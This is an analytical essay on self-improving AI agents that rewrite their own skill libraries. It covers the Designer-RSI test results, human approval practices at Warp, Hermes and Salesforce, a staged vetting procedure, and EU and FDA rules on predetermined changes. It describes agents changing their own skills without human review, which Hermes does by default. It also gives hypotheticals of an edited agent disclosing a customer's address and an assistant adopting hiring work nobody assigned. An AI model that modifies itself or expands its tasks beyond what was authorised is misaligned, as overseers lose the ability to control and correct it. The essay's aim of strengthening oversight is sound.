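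Over five rounds, 200 proposals passed and 167 failed, a rejection rate of 46%. New skills failed slightly more often (67 of 136) than revisions (100 of 231). Du and colleagues take this as confirmation that the test filters out bad edits, but they didn't run the loop without the test, so the rate shows only that it is selective. Four briefs also leave plenty of room for luck. If a worthless revision wins, loses or ties each brief by chance, with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, it passes

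0.8⁴ − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.28

or 28% of the time. The first term is the chance of no losses, and the second removes the cases where every brief is a tie.

The final library did improve the agent's work on 200 briefs that people had written and the loop had never used.

| Skill library | Skills | Completeness, out of 100 | Judge preferred it to no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.1 | – |
| Help pages only | 76 | 68.6 | 46.4% |
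| Help pages, revised | 76 | 69.0 | 48.6% |
| Help pages plus new skills, none revised | 139 | 69.8 | 49.4% |
| Full system | 139 | 74.0 | 58.5% |

The help pages cover one feature at a time, which is probably why skills based on them didn't help with whole designs. On four external design benchmarks, the judge rated the full system's work better 61.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. All these judgements came from models, and Du and colleagues have not yet run their planned study with human users.

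The results also show a weakness in approving changes one at a time. After the fourth round, 90% of the held-out designs reached a completeness of at least 0.3, down from 96% a round earlier and below the 94% the agent reached with no skills. Every new skill had passed its test, but only on the kind of brief that had prompted it, and the agent had begun to use some of them on similar requests. The figure rose to 98% after the fifth round, which consisted mostly of revisions. A company that checked only individual skills would have missed the six-point drop, although it amounts to only 12 designs and chance may explain part of it.

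Replaying four briefs, with at least two sets of photos for each and two versions of the skill, takes at least 16 runs per proposed revision. For 231 revisions, that is about 3,700 runs, roughly twice the 1,869 the system learned from.

People reviewed the initial skills, but models propose, test and accept every later change without human approval. The system keeps each version, so an engineer can restore an earlier version of a single skill. The experiments ran offline, and a company could add human approval before release. It would have good reason to, because the judge compares images only on how well they fulfil the brief, so if the brief asks for a misleading advertisement, the judge picks the more convincing one. Du and colleagues say that deployment needs content safeguards, access controls and human oversight.

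### Feedback from the people who use the agent

Warp, which makes a programming environment, requires a person to approve changes that an agent proposes to a skill. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes an agent that labels incoming bug reports and suggestions. The agent once left out a label that tells contributors they can start designing a solution, and a maintainer commented to explain why the label applied. A second agent, which runs on a schedule, collected such comments and drafted a small edit to the first agent's skill. It submitted the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that developers review before it takes effect.

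The article is good evidence of how Warp arranged the work but weak evidence that the agents improved, because it gives no before-and-after measurements and appears on the website of Anthropic, which supplies Warp's models. Its advice on bad feedback is still sensible. Warp assumes that some feedback will be wrong, limits whose comments count, and has a person either filter the feedback or do the final review. These precautions matter in a public project, where an outsider could otherwise teach the agent something harmful by leaving a comment.

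Hermes, an open-source agent, does much more without asking. About every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews the conversation and may write or change skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a guide to the feature that maintains the skill library, this review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those the user wrote by hand. "Pinning" a skill stops the agent from deleting it but not from editing it. Once the review has edited a skill that came with Hermes, software updates no longer overwrite that skill, so the user may miss the developers' corrections.

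Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a setting in Hermes that holds every change until the user has seen the differences and accepted or rejected them. The setting is off by default. Hermes also records who or what made each change and can undo a single edit, but if it fails to write the record, the change goes through anyway. These defaults suit someone experimenting on a personal computer better than a business, especially since Hermes's own learning method had the highest harm rate of any combination tested in *Practice Makes Unsafe*.

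Salesforce, a business software company, requires different approval for different types of file. In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes a skill for writing other skills. A weekly loop revises this skill using reviewers' comments. The loop runs only after at least 15 new contributions have been merged, so that it doesn't learn one reviewer's taste. It makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines, and it stops if any test result gets worse. It made changes in only two of its first six cycles, then made five more after the conventions for skills changed and reviewers began to complain again.

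| System | Automatic | Approved by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Designer-RSI | Grading, proposing, testing and accepting changes | Initial skills only |
| Warp | Collecting feedback and proposing edits | Every edit |
| Hermes, default settings | Reviewing conversations and changing skills | Nothing |
| Hermes, approval on | Reviewing conversations and drafting changes | Every change to a skill |
| Salesforce | Collecting comments, editing and testing | Changes to the main skills |

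Salesforce allows changes to some files it considers low-risk, including evaluation data and bot settings, without human approval if they pass automated tests and review by a bot. That seems a mistake if the data or settings help decide which later changes pass, because an edit that users don't notice immediately could still let a bad skill through later.

### One edit, from proposal to release

Suppose a shop's support agent keeps asking customers for order numbers they don't have. After several complaints, a model proposes adding this line to the agent's skill for delivery questions: "If the customer has no order number, find the order by email address." A careful procedure would go as follows.

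1. **Record the origin.** The system saves the complaints, the old and new text, and the model that wrote the edit. A reviewer can then see whether the complaints came from many customers or from one person with several accounts.
2. **Limit the scope.** The edit applies only to delivery questions and gives the agent no new tools or permissions.
3. **Test old and new tasks.** Both versions answer fresh delivery questions as well as requests that the agent already handles. If the edit breaks 2% of old tasks, 20 replays will miss the problem 67% of the time, while 150 will miss it only 5% of the time.
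4. **Check safety.** A tester gives another customer's email address and asks where the parcel is going. The revised agent reveals a home address. The edit has to change, so that the agent searches by email only when the customer has signed in to that account. Then it goes through the third step again.
5. **Approve according to the stakes.** A change of tone might need only the tests. This edit involves personal data, so a named member of staff who understands the risk has to accept it. Changes to the tests or to the approval rules need the strictest review.
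6. **Release in stages.** The new skill handles 5% of delivery questions for a week while staff watch complaints and read a sample of conversations.
7. **Keep a way back.** If something goes wrong, the shop restores the old skill and looks for other skills or memories that the agent wrote while using the new one. It can't take back an address that the agent has already disclosed.

The third step has the best experimental support. Counting the tasks that an edit fixes and breaks, as SAGE does, led to better final scores than SkillOpt's ordinary test. Replaying old tasks also exposed a version of one agent that had begun to fail nearly all of them. But Hu and Tang found that a strict test with too few tasks rejects good edits.

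The evidence for limiting the scope of changes is less direct. One coding harness could no longer fix bugs after it gained a rule meant only for writing tests, which shows the harm a badly scoped change can do. The evidence for keeping old versions is also indirect, because the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive to help the search for better agents, not to recover from harm in use. Safety checks have been tested directly in trials, including those of SafeEvolve, which reduced harm but also considerably reduced the amount of work completed.

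The case for recording origins, staged release and human approval rests mostly on engineering judgement. None of the experiments described so far measured how often people catch a dangerous edit. A tired reviewer could easily accept the line about email addresses, since it is short, polite and responds to a real complaint. People are probably most useful as a check when they see few edits, each with its test results, and have time to reject one.

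The full procedure is also excessive for trivial edits, such as punctuation changes. If a company makes staff read hundreds of harmless changes, they may start approving changes without reading them. This is the argument for approving small edits automatically, as long as the limits on what counts as small are themselves hard to change.

### Approving changes before anyone has written them

Regulators face a similar problem when a product keeps changing after they have assessed it. One answer is to assess the future changes along with the product. The maker describes what may change, by how much and how it will test the result, and can then make those changes without a new assessment.

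The EU's AI Act allows some changes to high-risk systems to be assessed before release. The high-risk category covers certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products. A design agent would normally fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains the purpose of the rule, the original assessment must also have covered those changes.

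A change can be "approved in advance" without an outsider approving it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, Article 43 has providers do the assessment themselves. A company could therefore write the plan for its agent's future changes and also judge whether that plan meets the law, although authorities can investigate later.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops. For example, a hiring agent might learn from which applicants succeed in interviews. If it ranks people with career breaks low, they rarely get interviews, so the agent collects little evidence that it was wrong. The refund agent described earlier had a similar gap in its evidence.

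Neither rule has much practical force yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a law that postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July. The law didn't change the rules on feedback loops and predetermined changes. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but the assessments under that article check compliance with requirements that don't apply until the new dates.

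In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve them as "predetermined change control plans". Under FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised two years later, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows the authorised plan, but a change outside it may need a new review. For example, a plan might let the maker of a heart monitor retrain its model on new recordings, as long as the new version still detects at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed test.

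### Could open-ended skill writing qualify?

A plan for retraining the heart monitor can specify the input, the output and the minimum score. An agent that writes skills may produce an instruction nobody had thought of, which is much of its appeal. A provider can't describe that instruction in advance, but it may be able to describe limits that every instruction must stay within.

For a hiring agent, the plan might allow new skills for reading dates from differently formatted CVs. It could keep the tools and ranking criteria fixed, set a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants and require a rollback if accuracy for any group falls below it. A skill that lowers the rank of people with career breaks would be outside the plan, even if managers liked the results. Such a plan seems compatible with the AI Act's wording, but the question isn't settled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the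 AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, says that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. When it appeared in June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

The two kinds of update in Designer-RSI would probably fare differently. A provider can plan for revisions that make a skill do the same job more reliably, but drafting a new skill whenever users ask for something the agent can't do expands its work in directions its users choose. CERRE lists added tools, new data sources and prompts that unlock new abilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk. Hermes's default, which lets the agent write any skill at any time, would be very hard to fit into either the European or the American scheme.

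Even changes that follow an approved plan can interact badly. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and the estimate sets the sensitivity of a ward alarm. The estimator's maker releases an update that follows its approved plan and is more accurate for older patients. The alarm then receives scores unlike those its maker tested, and may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The fourth round of Designer-RSI suggests that skills in one library depend on each other in the same way. A plan for an agent that writes skills would therefore need regular tests of the whole library as well as tests of each edit.

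General-purpose assistants are harder still, because they usually have no original assessment to compare a change with. Suppose an office assistant sees personnel staff comparing CVs and writes itself a skill for ranking applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but nobody chose to deploy the assistant for it. CERRE finds that the Act's rule on who becomes responsible when a system's purpose changes isn't well suited to cases where the new purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour. Until the law is clearer, the company's approval step may be the only time anyone asks what a new skill is for.
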